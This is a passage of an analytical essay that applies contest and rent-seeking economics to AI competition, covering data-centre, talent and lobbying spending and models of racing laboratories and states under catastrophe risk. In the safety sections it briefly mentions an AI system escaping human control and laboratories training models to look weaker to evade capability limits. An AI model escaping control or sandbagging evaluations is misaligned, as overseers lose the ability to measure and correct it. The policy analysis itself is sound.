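X = nv / (2(1 − nb))

The net value in the table is the winners' combined gain, n(v + bX), minus what both groups spend. As before, n is 5 and v is 100.

| b | Selfish groups spend | Net value | Fully cohesive groups spend | Net value |
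|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 450 | 250 | 250 |
| 0.1 | 56 | 472 | 500 | 250 |
| 0.15 | 59 | 485 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 0.3 | 71 | 536 | All they have | Depends on their budget |

One unit of spending adds nb to the whole prize. When nb is below 1, as in the first three rows, the extra spending that cohesion brings adds less to the prize than the amount spent, so it is a net loss. At b = 0.1, cohesion raises spending from 56 to 500 and cuts the net value from 472 to 250.

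Cohesive groups end up with 250, half the original prize, in all three rows. When the prize grows faster, they spend just enough more to cancel the growth. Selfish groups keep some of the benefit because they increase their spending only slightly.

At b = 0.3, each unit spent adds 1.5 to the prize, and free-riding becomes the problem. Selfish members spend only 71 in total, although more spending would make both groups richer on average. Fully cohesive members would spend everything they had. If each of the ten members had a budget of 100, they would spend 1,000 and the prize would grow to 2,000, for a net value of 1,000.

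Spite doesn't help in the same way, because it raises only the first term. When A spends more, B's chance of winning falls, but B's expected share of the growth depends on B's own spending and doesn't change. With b at 0.1, two groups that are both fully cohesive and fully spiteful spend 1,000 on a prize that has grown to 1,000.

Growth below the threshold also makes the earlier prisoner's dilemma harsher. With b at 0.1, two selfish groups expect 236 each. If only one becomes fully cohesive, it gets 405 and its rival gets 45. If both do, they get 125 each. A leader has more reason than before to unite her own side, but both sides lose more when both leaders succeed.

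The product nb leaves out everyone outside the winning group. A customer who would pay $1,000 for a service that costs $200 gains $800, which no laboratory receives. Suppose each unit of spending is also worth 0.6 to outsiders. With b at 0.1, a unit then adds 1.1 in all, and the net value to everyone is 550 with cohesive groups and 506 with selfish ones. Harm to outsiders, such as higher electricity bills near a data centre, lowers the value of spending, as would a catastrophe that destroyed the prize.

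### When the first units add most

A tenth research team rarely adds as much as the first, so the linear formula cannot be right at every scale. Chung (1996), in *Rent-Seeking Contest When the Prize Increases with Aggregate Efforts*, assumed diminishing returns. The first units of effort add more to the prize than they cost, and each later unit adds less than the one before. Every contender's effort enlarges the prize, including the losers'.

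Chung asked whether contenders would spend too much or too little. A contender who spends more lowers the others' chances, which encourages too much spending, but also enlarges a prize that others may win, which encourages too little. In the ordinary Tullock lottery, the first effect is always stronger. When total spending is at the level that leaves the largest surplus after costs, one more unit hardly changes the surplus but raises the spender's chance of getting it, so every contender wants to spend more. The one exception Chung found is that total spending can fall short of the level that leaves the largest surplus if extra spending does very little to improve a contender's chance.

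In Chung's worked example, the prize is twice the square root of total spending. The amounts below are multiplied by 100 to make them easier to read. The surplus, which is the prize minus total spending, is largest when spending is 100 and the prize is 200, leaving 100. Two contenders spend 225 in total for a prize of 300, leaving 75. Four spend 306 for a prize of 350, leaving 44, and the surplus shrinks towards zero as the number of contenders grows.

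Chung's contenders are single players, so the result applies to fully cohesive groups but not to groups whose members free-ride. Two selfish groups of five who share this prize equally would spend only 9 in total, which would produce a prize of 60 and leave a surplus of 51. Cohesive groups would keep 75. The largest possible surplus, 100, requires a cohesion of about 0.58. Under diminishing returns, then, more cohesion can raise the surplus up to a point and lower it after that.

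The example also shows why a good overall return is weak evidence that the last unit was well spent. The two contenders spend 225 and get back 300, or 1.33 per unit, but the last unit added only 0.67.

### Which loyalties selection would favour

Cheikbossian's *The evolutionary stability of in-group altruism in productive and destructive group contests* compares productive contests, such as patent races, where every group's effort enlarges the prize, with destructive ones, such as wars, where effort shrinks it. Evolutionarily stable altruism towards teammates is weaker in productive contests, although one might expect a growing prize to favour people who work hard for their team. If the contest is strongly productive, selection even favours spite towards teammates, though this is less likely when groups are small and many of them compete.

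We can see why by adding the growing prize to Konrad and Morath's calculation for two groups of five. With a fixed prize, anyone who spends a little more than the rest improves her relative position, because she harms five rivals and helps only four teammates.

When a player's effort makes the prize larger, her teammates each gain an extra b and her rivals lose nothing more, so the other nine players do better and her relative advantage shrinks. At b = 0.1, selection favours spending about 6 per cent more than selfish people do, compared with 11 per cent more when the prize is fixed. At b = −0.1, where effort destroys part of the prize, selection favours spending 16 per cent more.

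The extra effort disappears when nb is exactly 1, the same threshold as before. Above that, selection favours people who do less for their team than a selfish person would. At b = 0.3, they spend 7 per cent less. Selection of this kind would therefore reduce loyalty exactly where more of it would make both groups richer. These effects are small and concern inherited preferences, whereas a laboratory's managers can change incentives quickly by offering a bonus.

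Cheikbossian and Rosaz (2025), in *Productive and Destructive Group Contests*, ran a laboratory test of how people respond when a prize grows or shrinks with effort. Participants spent more than predicted whether the prize was fixed or not. Individual spending was no higher when the prize grew with effort than when it was fixed. Spending fell when the prize shrank with effort, but the drop was smaller when more groups competed.

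The lack of response to the prize's growth counts against the idea that participants spent so much because they valued their teammates' gains as much as their own. In the running example, raising b from 0 to 0.1 doubles the spending of fully cohesive groups but increases that of selfish groups by 11 per cent, which an experiment could easily miss. Participants may instead have wanted to win and given little thought to how the prize was growing.

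### Sorting what AI contestants spend

One could sort actual spending by asking whether one more dollar on each item adds more than a dollar to everyone's combined gains or mainly moves existing gains from one side to the other. Most items do some of each.

Data centres are by far the largest investment. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make capital investments of $720–740 billion in 2026, and they spent more than $210 billion of it in the third quarter (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). The year's total is nearly three times that of two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Not all of this is for AI, and about a third of Amazon's third-quarter spending went to businesses other than cloud.

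Most of this spending looks productive, since customers rent the machines and Amazon expects its cloud revenue to grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. But the companies are also in a hurry. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that spreading the investment over 25 years might be "more convenient", but that this was not the world they lived in. Google put about 65 per cent of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. Equipment bought early to keep up with a rival loses much of its value before demand catches up.

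No one can observe what these companies would have spent without rivals, so the conflict share, the part of their spending that serves only to keep pace, is a guess. Even if it were as low as one dollar in ten, conflict spending on data centres in 2026 would be about $73 billion, roughly thirty times what companies have pledged to the government's Genesis Mission.

Research, the next item on the list, is the clearest case of a prize that grows with effort, because its results spread. An idea that takes one laboratory a year of work can soon serve all of them. The discoverer therefore captures only part of the gain, so Chung's point about too little spending applies more to research than to anything else on the list. However, a laboratory that tunes its model to overtake a competitor on a public ranking may add little that users would notice.

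Bidding for staff looks like conflict spending at first. In *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, an opinion piece for the Chinese business site Huxiu, 宁 (2026) argues that employers base their offers on what they would lose if a rival hired the person. Meta recruited 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, a net loss of seven.

The sums offered in the competition for AI talent are uncertain. *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟, 2026) cites reports of packages of up to $300 million over four years. It also notes that Meta's chief technology officer and some of those involved denied reports of $100 million signing bonuses.

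But a salary only transfers money from the company to the researcher, whereas a server bought for the same sum took materials and labour to make. Society does lose the months that teams are set back when people leave, and the work the recruits would otherwise have done. By one count that 钟 reports, four leading American laboratories have hired more than 80 professors from American universities in the past few years, and those professors no longer train students there.

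Researchers who change companies also spread what they know. They call their knowledge of model sizes, data mixtures and training tricks "recipes", and 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* describes how they carry these recipes from one Chinese company to the next and raise the standard of the whole industry. Zhou Chang, for example, joined ByteDance from Alibaba in 2024 and helped lay the basis for its video model Seedance. The same payment can therefore both take talent from a rival and spread technology, and which effect is larger probably varies from hire to hire.

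Lobbying and election spending mostly redistribute gains, though an industry as a whole can use them to enlarge its own prize. Chung cites work by the economist Arye Hillman in which firms get more protection from foreign competition as their total spending on seeking it rises. Their customers fund this gain through higher prices, so the spending looks productive if we count only the contestants. Laboratories that compete for users may likewise lobby together for lighter rules. Removing pointless rules would benefit everyone, but removing rules that prevent harm would expose other people to that harm.

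The total amount of rent-seeking is hard to measure directly. *Rent Seeking*, a survey in the CESifo working paper series, attributes this to missing data and to denials that any rent-seeking took place. For example, a company that pays for an advertisement about the threat from China can describe it as public information.

Economists disagree about whether litigation shrinks or enlarges the prize. Cheikbossian and Rosaz give lawsuits as an example of a contest that shrinks it, since legal fees come out of what the parties are fighting over. Chung cites the legal scholar Richard Posner for the opposite view, that money spent on a case gives the court more information and makes a correct decision more likely. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department could have both effects. It takes up both sides' time and lawyers, and every other laboratory would learn from a ruling how far the government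 may go in punishing a supplier.

Duplicated secret work is closer to pure conflict spending, because the second laboratory pays to discover something the first already knows. Governments also duplicate work without secrecy. In *Beyond the Space Race*, Scott lists five American federal agencies that launched overlapping pilot projects on trustworthy AI in the 2025 budget year. Some repetition is useful, because a result is more reliable when two teams reach it separately, and one laboratory can step in when another's model is withdrawn.

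Export-control enforcement is meant to weaken the other side, so it is the most obvious case of conflict spending on the list, but it works differently from the spending in the formula. Suppose controls double what a unit of effort costs the members of B, and both groups are selfish. A's chance of winning rises from one half to two thirds, and the groups' combined costs fall from 50 to 44 because B competes less hard. Their combined effort falls further, from 50 to 33. The controls save money if the prize is fixed, but if effort is research that enlarges the prize, a third of that research is lost.

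These figures leave out the cost of inspectors and companies' paperwork. Scott argues that the American controls of 2022 led to overlapping regimes that require companies to certify compliance with several sets of rules. Keeping chips away from dangerous users would have some value even without a rival, so part of the cost of the controls should not be attributed to the competition.

### No finish line

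Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that "race" misdescribes the competition between the United States and China. The space race had a clear end when astronauts planted a flag on the Moon, but AI competition has no such moment. A lead brings only temporary advantages unless one side conquers or permanently disables the other. Scott makes a similar comparison and adds that people disagree about what artificial general intelligence, the supposed goal, would be.

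Arbel and Tokson also argue that knowledge leaks. Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it said little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories of training on its models' answers, collected in more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Customers can also switch easily between companies' models, so being first is worth less than in a market where users are locked in.

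Much of this can be true without ending the contest. Suppose the lead is worth 300 a year to each member of the side that holds it, but lasts only four months, so each lead is worth 100. Two selfish groups spend 50 fighting for it three times a year, or 150 a year. If a single race decided who held the lead for ten years, each member would have 3,000 at stake and the groups would spend 1,500 once, which is also 150 a year. Groups can therefore spend as much on a race with no finish line as on one with a finish line, provided that each round has to be fought afresh.

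Leaks reduce spending because they weaken the link between a side's effort and its chance of winning. If half of what each side learns reaches the other, a unit spent by A counts as one unit for A and half a unit for B. Spending by selfish groups on a fixed prize then falls from 50 to 17. With b at 0.1, spending by fully cohesive groups falls from 500 to 125. Laboratories and governments have good reasons to stop leaks, but the more leaks they stop, the closer spending gets to 50 and 500.

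Some leads are also harder to copy than others. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips have lasted for decades, because they depend on factories, capital and skills that are hard to copy. They think AI is different because its advances spread through papers, public interfaces and hired researchers. Yet they also expect the final bottlenecks in AI to be hardware, industrial capacity and electricity. A developer across the Pacific can reproduce a training recipe in four months, but can't build several hundred billion dollars' worth of data centres in that time. If the advantage comes to depend on physical infrastructure, leads could last longer than the history of o1 suggests.

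The other way a lead might last is through self-improvement, if AI systems that speed up AI research let the leader pull steadily further ahead. Arbel and Tokson doubt this would happen, because returns to research usually diminish and a rival would catch up once its own systems reached the same stage. Whether they are right depends on how much each advance in AI speeds up the next, and AI already does part of the research at the leading laboratories.

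Defenders of the race framing can also reply that some gains are relative. The American AI Action Plan predicts that the side with the largest AI ecosystem will write the world's AI standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits". If two armies improve their targeting equally, neither gains an advantage, and both have spent money on it. Market share is also relative within a year, since a customer who moves to one supplier leaves another, although the market may be growing and customers benefit from the competition. Standards are only partly relative, because agreeing on one makes the market larger for everyone, but whose standard it is determines who earns the most from it.

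Gan's model of three laboratories treats this as a matter of degree. It separates the commercial prize that the laboratories contest from the rest of the industry's final value, and it lets the reward for arriving early vary, down to zero when arriving early does not improve a laboratory's chance of winning the prize. The sceptics' evidence gives reason to think that the contested part is smaller, and the reward for speed lower, than politicians suggest. It does not show that either is zero, and Arbel and Tokson themselves say that an American lead is worth having.

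Their argument about the effect of race talk bears more directly on cohesion. Believing there is a race can start one, because each government treats the other's investment as proof that the competition is real. Contestants spend according to what they believe the prize is worth. Suppose the members of two fully cohesive groups of five believe victory is worth 100 to each of them, when it is worth only 40. Together the groups will spend 250 on a prize worth 200 to the winning group, while selfish groups with the same mistaken belief would spend 50.

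## What if racing can destroy the prize?

AI research can enlarge the prize, but it might also destroy it. If a laboratory in a hurry built a system that escaped human control, its rivals could lose as much as it did, however careful they had been. This is a shared hazard, a risk of catastrophe that rises for every contender when any one of them speeds up.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first formal model of an AI race that can destroy the prize. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by skimping on precautions. The winner's precautions then determine the chance of a disaster that ruins everyone. In the model, more teams and more enmity between them can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More information about the teams' capabilities also increases the danger, because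 a team that knows its rivals are close has a reason to cut corners that it might not otherwise have.

### A prize that shrinks with spending

The formula for a prize that grows with spending also works for one that shrinks. Suppose that every unit either side spends adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that leaves the winners with nothing. If each winner stands to gain 100, one unit of spending lowers each winner's expected gain by 0.1, so b is −0.1.

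Two selfish groups of five spend 45 in total, a little less than the 50 they would spend on a safe prize. The chance of catastrophe is 4.5 per cent, and the prize is worth 95 on average to each winner. Two fully cohesive groups spend 167, which raises the chance of catastrophe to 17 per cent and lowers the prize's average value to each winner to 83. The groups' combined net value falls from 432 to 250.

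The hazard cuts selfish groups' spending by only a tenth. It cuts cohesive groups' spending by a third, from the 250 they would spend on a safe prize, because their members also consider what their teammates stand to lose. But they ignore their rivals' losses, and when the two groups are equally likely to win, half of the damage to the prize falls on the rivals.

### Three laboratories and a common rule

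Gan calculates how much faster laboratories would go when competing than under a rule that bound them all. Three laboratories race through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, and each chooses what share of it to use for making its models more capable. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

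The danger in any month is greater if the models are more capable or improving faster, and smaller if safety researchers have had longer to work. A year of safety research removes almost two-thirds of the danger at every later level of capability, so delay can make the whole process safer. A catastrophe at any of the three laboratories destroys the value of all of them.

The laboratories also compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. Their chances of winning depend on the gaps between their arrival dates, and a laboratory that arrives a year before another is 2.5 times as likely to win.

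| | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed wins no prize, but each counts only its own losses | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets one share for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The figures in the top row are inputs. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the pull of the contest so that the laboratories choose 50 per cent. The other rows therefore show what follows from a dangerous scenario and do not measure how strongly the contest pulls real laboratories.

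A share of 0.06 per cent is close to a halt, but the laboratories still reach the end because after 69 months they have almost 3,000 times as much computing power as at the start. If the common rule could delay arrival by no more than 12 months, the takeoff would last 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 per cent.

Two forces make competing laboratories move faster than they would under the common rule. A laboratory that speeds up endangers the value of all three companies but counts only its own loss, which Gan calls the hazard externality. It also raises its chance of winning the prize at the others' expense, without making the prize any larger.

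Gan compares the forces by asking how much one more month of delay must reduce the accumulated hazard before a laboratory will accept it. Under a common rule, a 0.25 per cent reduction is enough, because it covers the cost of receiving profits a month later. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger needs three times as much, or 0.75 per cent. The contest adds another 7.5 percentage points, for a total of about 8.3 per cent.

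The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the way to the level under the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first cuts it to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the danger responds three times as strongly to every reward for speed.

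The contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap, averaged over both orders. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest's average share drops to 44 per cent. The claim that commercial rivalry is the main cause of the danger therefore holds best for people who think the danger is very high.

### More laboratories, more danger

In the same model, two laboratories run a 53 per cent risk of catastrophe. With four, the laboratories put 95 per cent of their computing power into research, the most they can, and the risk rises to 81 per cent. Each added laboratory gives the others one more rival to take the prize from, and each laboratory then takes a smaller share of the danger into account.

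Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result from a different starting point. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In the paper's model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises.

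There is also a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market is above or below that size. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can each help in some circumstances.

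### What the accord and open publication would change

The White House accord of September 2026 commits its signatories to controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, it therefore does not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster. Turning the commitments into law would not change this, since each company would still choose its own speed.

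The audits might still persuade laboratories to do more safety work. If every laboratory raised its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. They would offset part of the benefit by raising their research share from 50 to 75 per cent, the most their remaining computing power allows. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the chance would be 4 per cent.

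Restraint by one laboratory achieves slightly less. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, and this reduction is about a quarter of what a common rule achieves.

Full open publication, by contrast, slows all three laboratories to the pace of the common rule. If each immediately published every finding about capabilities, they would all work from one shared frontier and none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each laboratory's research would also advance all three, so each would weigh the full danger against its own impatience.

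This is a stronger version of the earlier result that leaks reduce spending, but Gan lists ways in which real publication falls short of the ideal. A delay before release restores part of the head start, private research gives laboratories a reason to speed up again, and foreign rivals can read whatever is public. Chinese laboratories that release their models' weights, but not everything they learned in making them, also fall some way short.

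### When rivals hold back without a rule

In Gan's model, laboratories choose a research share once and keep to it. But firms that can watch and respond to each other may restrain themselves. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm is ahead of safety. The firms can race at top speed or keep level with safety.

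In one of their examples, a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and safety advances at half the top speed. Racing instead of pacing therefore adds 0.5 to a firm's speed. If both firms race, each one's profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1), or 0.5. If the rival races whatever happens, a firm that slows down gives up growth of 0.5 × 2, or 1. These two numbers are the thresholds for the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth what it actually is:

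- Below 0.5, the firms are better off racing together than pacing together, and neither will hold back for good.
- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Each firm does what it expects the other to do, although both would prefer to pace.
- Above 1, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because slowing down pays even against a rival that never does.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety advanced at 80 per cent of the top speed, the thresholds would fall to 0.2 and 0.4.

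In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each side believes the other will do. A campaign that convinced each side that the other would never hold back could start a race there, even if the prize, the danger and everyone's loyalty to their teammates stayed the same.

Firms must also be able to see what their rivals are doing. A firm that keeps a new model private before deploying it can race in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts. For moderate hazards, pacing lasts only if that delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside the laboratories, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten it.

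In their earlier *Racing to Ruin*, firms cannot restart once they have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh find that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would stop even if it expected its rival's technology to stay frozen. The race still goes at least as far as a monopolist would take it. If news of a stop travels slowly, there is also an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes.

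The outcome also depends on trust when each firm suspects the other of being a type that never stops racing. With little trust, the firms always race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race until disaster. With high trust, two firms that are both willing to stop rarely race forever.

More transparency can make firms less likely to stop racing, unless news of a stop travels very fast. In one example, racing leads to disaster after one unit of time on average, and each firm thinks there is only an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units to arrive, the firms can stop together on a date they both expect. If it takes between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, each firm would rather keep going until it sees that the other has stopped, so both race. If it takes less than about 0.56 units, a firm does better to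 stop first and rely on the other to follow.

### States that race or pause

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets payoff A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents shared dangers such as uncontrolled AI or new weapons.

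Suppose A is 100, B is 40, and accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 75 per cent. Accelerating is then worth 0.25 × 60, or 15. If c is below 15, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country accelerates whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. If c is above 15, mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable.

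Mutual acceleration remains stable however high c is, because both countries suffer the full loss c as soon as one of them accelerates, so the second cannot reduce its loss by holding back. This result depends heavily on the assumption that one country's acceleration is enough to trigger the full loss. If each country's haste added to the danger separately, as in the models of firms, a sufficiently frightened country would slow down even if the other did not.

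When the two countries choose repeatedly until one of them builds AGI, caution is easier to sustain if AGI seems unlikely to arrive soon and careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime. Abraham and colleagues add that a threat to retaliate works only if each country can detect when the other accelerates.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the superintelligence. Consider two states that are level in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty. By their formulas, a state whose rival pauses should also pause if the harm from losing control would be more than 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. If the rival races, the state should pause only if the harm would be more than 8.9 times that value.

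Between 1.6 and 8.9, the outcome depends on trust, because it is stable for both sides to pause and also for both to race. If the loser gets 30 per cent of what the winner gets, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. In uneven contests, the leader may instead pause out of caution while the laggard races to overtake it.

Roussel and colleagues think a stable moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear a loss of control. They cite warnings by researchers, new government safety institutes and an October 2025 poll in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. But the model depends on how a state's leaders see the danger, and Trump has dismissed such warnings.

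### Adding members to the race

Nearly all these models treat each side as a single player. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries guide their firms' choices. Roussel and colleagues list the same simplification as a limit of their model, and mention that a governing party may care more about the next election than about the country's long-term interest. Fudenberg and Koh's firms pay nothing directly for development, and danger is the only drawback of research that Gan's laboratories consider. With no development expenses for members to leave to their teammates, there is no free-riding for cohesion to reduce.

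To see what members change, go back to the two groups of five and suppose that a catastrophe costs each of the ten people an amount L, on top of the lost prize. Let h be the chance of catastrophe that each unit of spending adds, which was 0.001. Total spending X then satisfies

v / (2X) = 1/w + h(v + L)

where w is the number of people whose interests a member counts, 1 if she is selfish and 5 if she is fully cohesive. The term 1/w represents the cost that she pays herself. Cohesion reduces it from 1 to 0.2, because more people's gains now justify her effort. The other term is the hazard, which cohesion leaves unchanged, because a member who counts her teammates' gains also counts their losses.

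The table compares a catastrophe that destroys only the prize with one in which each person also loses 1,000, ten times what a winner stands to gain. The chance of catastrophe is in brackets.

| | Only the prize is at risk | Each person also loses 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish groups | 45 (4.5%) | 24 (2.4%) |
| Fully cohesive groups | 167 (17%) | 38 (3.8%) |
| Fully cohesive and fully spiteful groups | 333 (33%) | 333 (33%) |

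Cohesion multiplies a group's spending by five if the prize is safe, but raises it by only about 60 per cent if people have much more to lose than the prize. As the potential loss L grows, the difference between selfish and cohesive groups almost disappears.

Spite removes this protection. A fully spiteful member counts her rivals' losses as gains, so when a catastrophe hurts both sides equally, the losses cancel out for her, and no catastrophe is large enough to make her group more careful. Even with mild spite (an *s* of 0.5), cohesive groups that would each lose 1,000 per person spend 94 instead of 38. In the online experiments, a contest reduced goodwill towards outsiders, and this effect is therefore especially dangerous when both sides face the same hazard.

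Cohesion can even slow a race between laboratories that would otherwise compete separately. Under Gan's formula, four separate laboratories will each accept a month of delay only if it cuts the hazard by at least 10.6 per cent. If they form two pairs and each laboratory counts its partner's gains and losses as its own, the same reasoning lowers the threshold to 3.7 per cent. Each would then put between 3 and 11 per cent of its computing power into research, instead of 95. The threshold falls because a laboratory gains nothing by taking the prize from its partner and now cares about its partner's survival as well as its own.

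This calculation leaves out the cost of chips and electricity, which free-riding members would try to leave to others. It also assumes that the partners share each other's gains and losses, which American laboratories do not.

A government that joins a bloc may change what the bloc counts as a loss. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms lose only their profits in a disaster, and they would pace more readily if they also counted the harm to society. A government has reason to count its citizens' lives, which should make its bloc more careful, unless the government cares even more about beating the other side.

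### Agreeing on a limit

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", as Fudenberg and Koh report in *Racing to Ruin*. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a statement urging the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and Hassabis backed the call.

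These proposals would replace the contest with a common rule. A laboratory that accepts a limit loses only time if its rivals slow down equally. A voluntary promise is much weaker because each laboratory would gain by breaking it. At the pace of Gan's common rule, one more month of delay reduces the hazard by 0.25 per cent, but a laboratory deciding for itself would wait another month only if that reduced the hazard by at least 8.3 per cent.

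The parties would have to choose what to limit. Gan's rule fixes the share of computing power that goes into research, so inspectors would need to know how the chips are being used, and a secret advance would still improve the odds of a party that cheated. A limit on capability would require a measure that everyone accepts and that laboratories cannot satisfy by training their models to look weaker. If the limit depended on progress in safety research, as it does in pacing, someone would have to judge that progress, and every company that wanted to move on would put pressure on that judge.

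Fudenberg and Koh write that critics of government intervention suspect it would mainly protect the leading companies. Competitors who agree to slow down together may also violate competition law. Gan thinks regulators can distinguish agreements on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

A rule that bound only American laboratories would be like one laboratory's restraint on a larger scale, because the contest with China would continue. Its effect would depend on whether Chinese laboratories slowed down in response and, if they did not, on whether Americans still supported the rule.

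## What if the same people and firms belong to several sides?

Rivals may hold back because they face the same danger or because they share members. Cross-cutting membership means belonging to, owning part of, or supplying more than one of the rival sides. Google builds its own models and owns part of Anthropic. Nvidia has sold chips to American and Chinese laboratories, and many researchers who studied in Beijing now work in California. Sociologists have long argued that such ties keep conflicts from becoming fierce, but only some of them give anyone a reason to spend less on the contest.

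### Conflicts that cross one another

The German sociologist Georg Simmel wrote about both conflict and overlapping group membership in the early twentieth century, in two essays that appeared together in English in *Conflict* (Simmel, 1955). The best-known illustration of how such membership affects conflict comes from the Nuer, cattle herders in what is now South Sudan. In the radio lecture *The Peace in the Feud*, Gluckman (1955) explained why their feuds did not tear them apart. When one man killed another, the victim's kin owed him vengeance. But Nuer men married outside their own clan and lived scattered among other families, so the avengers often had in-laws on the killer's side and herded cattle with them. People with ties to both sides pressed them to settle with a payment of cattle. The Nuer also fought the neighbouring Dinka, with whom they had few memberships in common.

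Coser (1956), in *The Functions of Social Conflict*, extended the idea to whole societies. People who belong to many groups commit only part of themselves to each. Their conflicts also divide them along different lines, so people don't split into the same two camps every time. Coser concluded that the more conflicts a society has, the less intense each one tends to be.

Closeness alone does not have this effect. Coser argues that members of tightly knit groups suppress their quarrels to protect the relationship, and that grievances pile up until a fight threatens it. Romano and colleagues found something similar in 51 countries, where people spent more to beat compatriots than foreigners.

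Conflict can also destroy ties. Coser thought that groups in constant struggle claim their members' whole loyalty and force dissenters out. *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel* also describes how a group at peace can tolerate some antagonistic members, but in a struggle those members must fall into line or leave. Enemies may therefore have few ties because they are fighting, so simply comparing connected and unconnected rivals cannot show that ties keep the peace.

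### What a tie is worth in the model

In the earlier example, two fully cohesive groups of five compete for a prize worth 500 to the winning group, and each group spends 125. If every member also gives a weight of λ (lambda) to the other group's payoff, which is the same as an *s* of −λ, the earlier formula gives a stake of 500(1 − λ) instead of 500, so total spending falls by the fraction λ. If λ is 0.2, total spending falls from 250 to 200. Each group still wins half the time, and its expected net payoff rises from 125 to 150.

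If only A's members have this regard for the other side, A wins 44 per cent of the time and total spending is 222. A's net payoff falls only slightly, from 125 to 123.5, because A saves almost as much on spending as it loses in expected winnings. B's net payoff rises to 154.

The result depends on which members have ties to the rival. Suppose only one of A's five members has friends or shares in B. She contributes less, but her four teammates still want the group to spend 125 and make up the difference. When efforts add up and every unit costs the same, the members with the weakest ties to the rival determine what the group spends. If each further unit costs a member more than the last, her restraint lowers the group's spending somewhat, because replacing her contribution is expensive.

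The same effort can also count in several contests at once. A Tour de France cyclist, for example, rides for both an individual and a team prize. In *The perks of being in the smaller team*, March and Sahm (2023) model players whose effort counts in a contest among all players and also in one between or within teams. They show that an organiser who wants the most effort should put all the prize money into the individual contest, because a team prize tempts members to free-ride.

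Their experiment gives this result little support. They divided groups of six students into a team of two and a team of four. Everyone competed for an individual prize of 600 points, and a further 600 points were at stake either between the teams or within them. The theory predicted total spending of 600 points per group when the extra points were at stake between teams and 873 when they were at stake within them, but participants spent about 930 in both cases.

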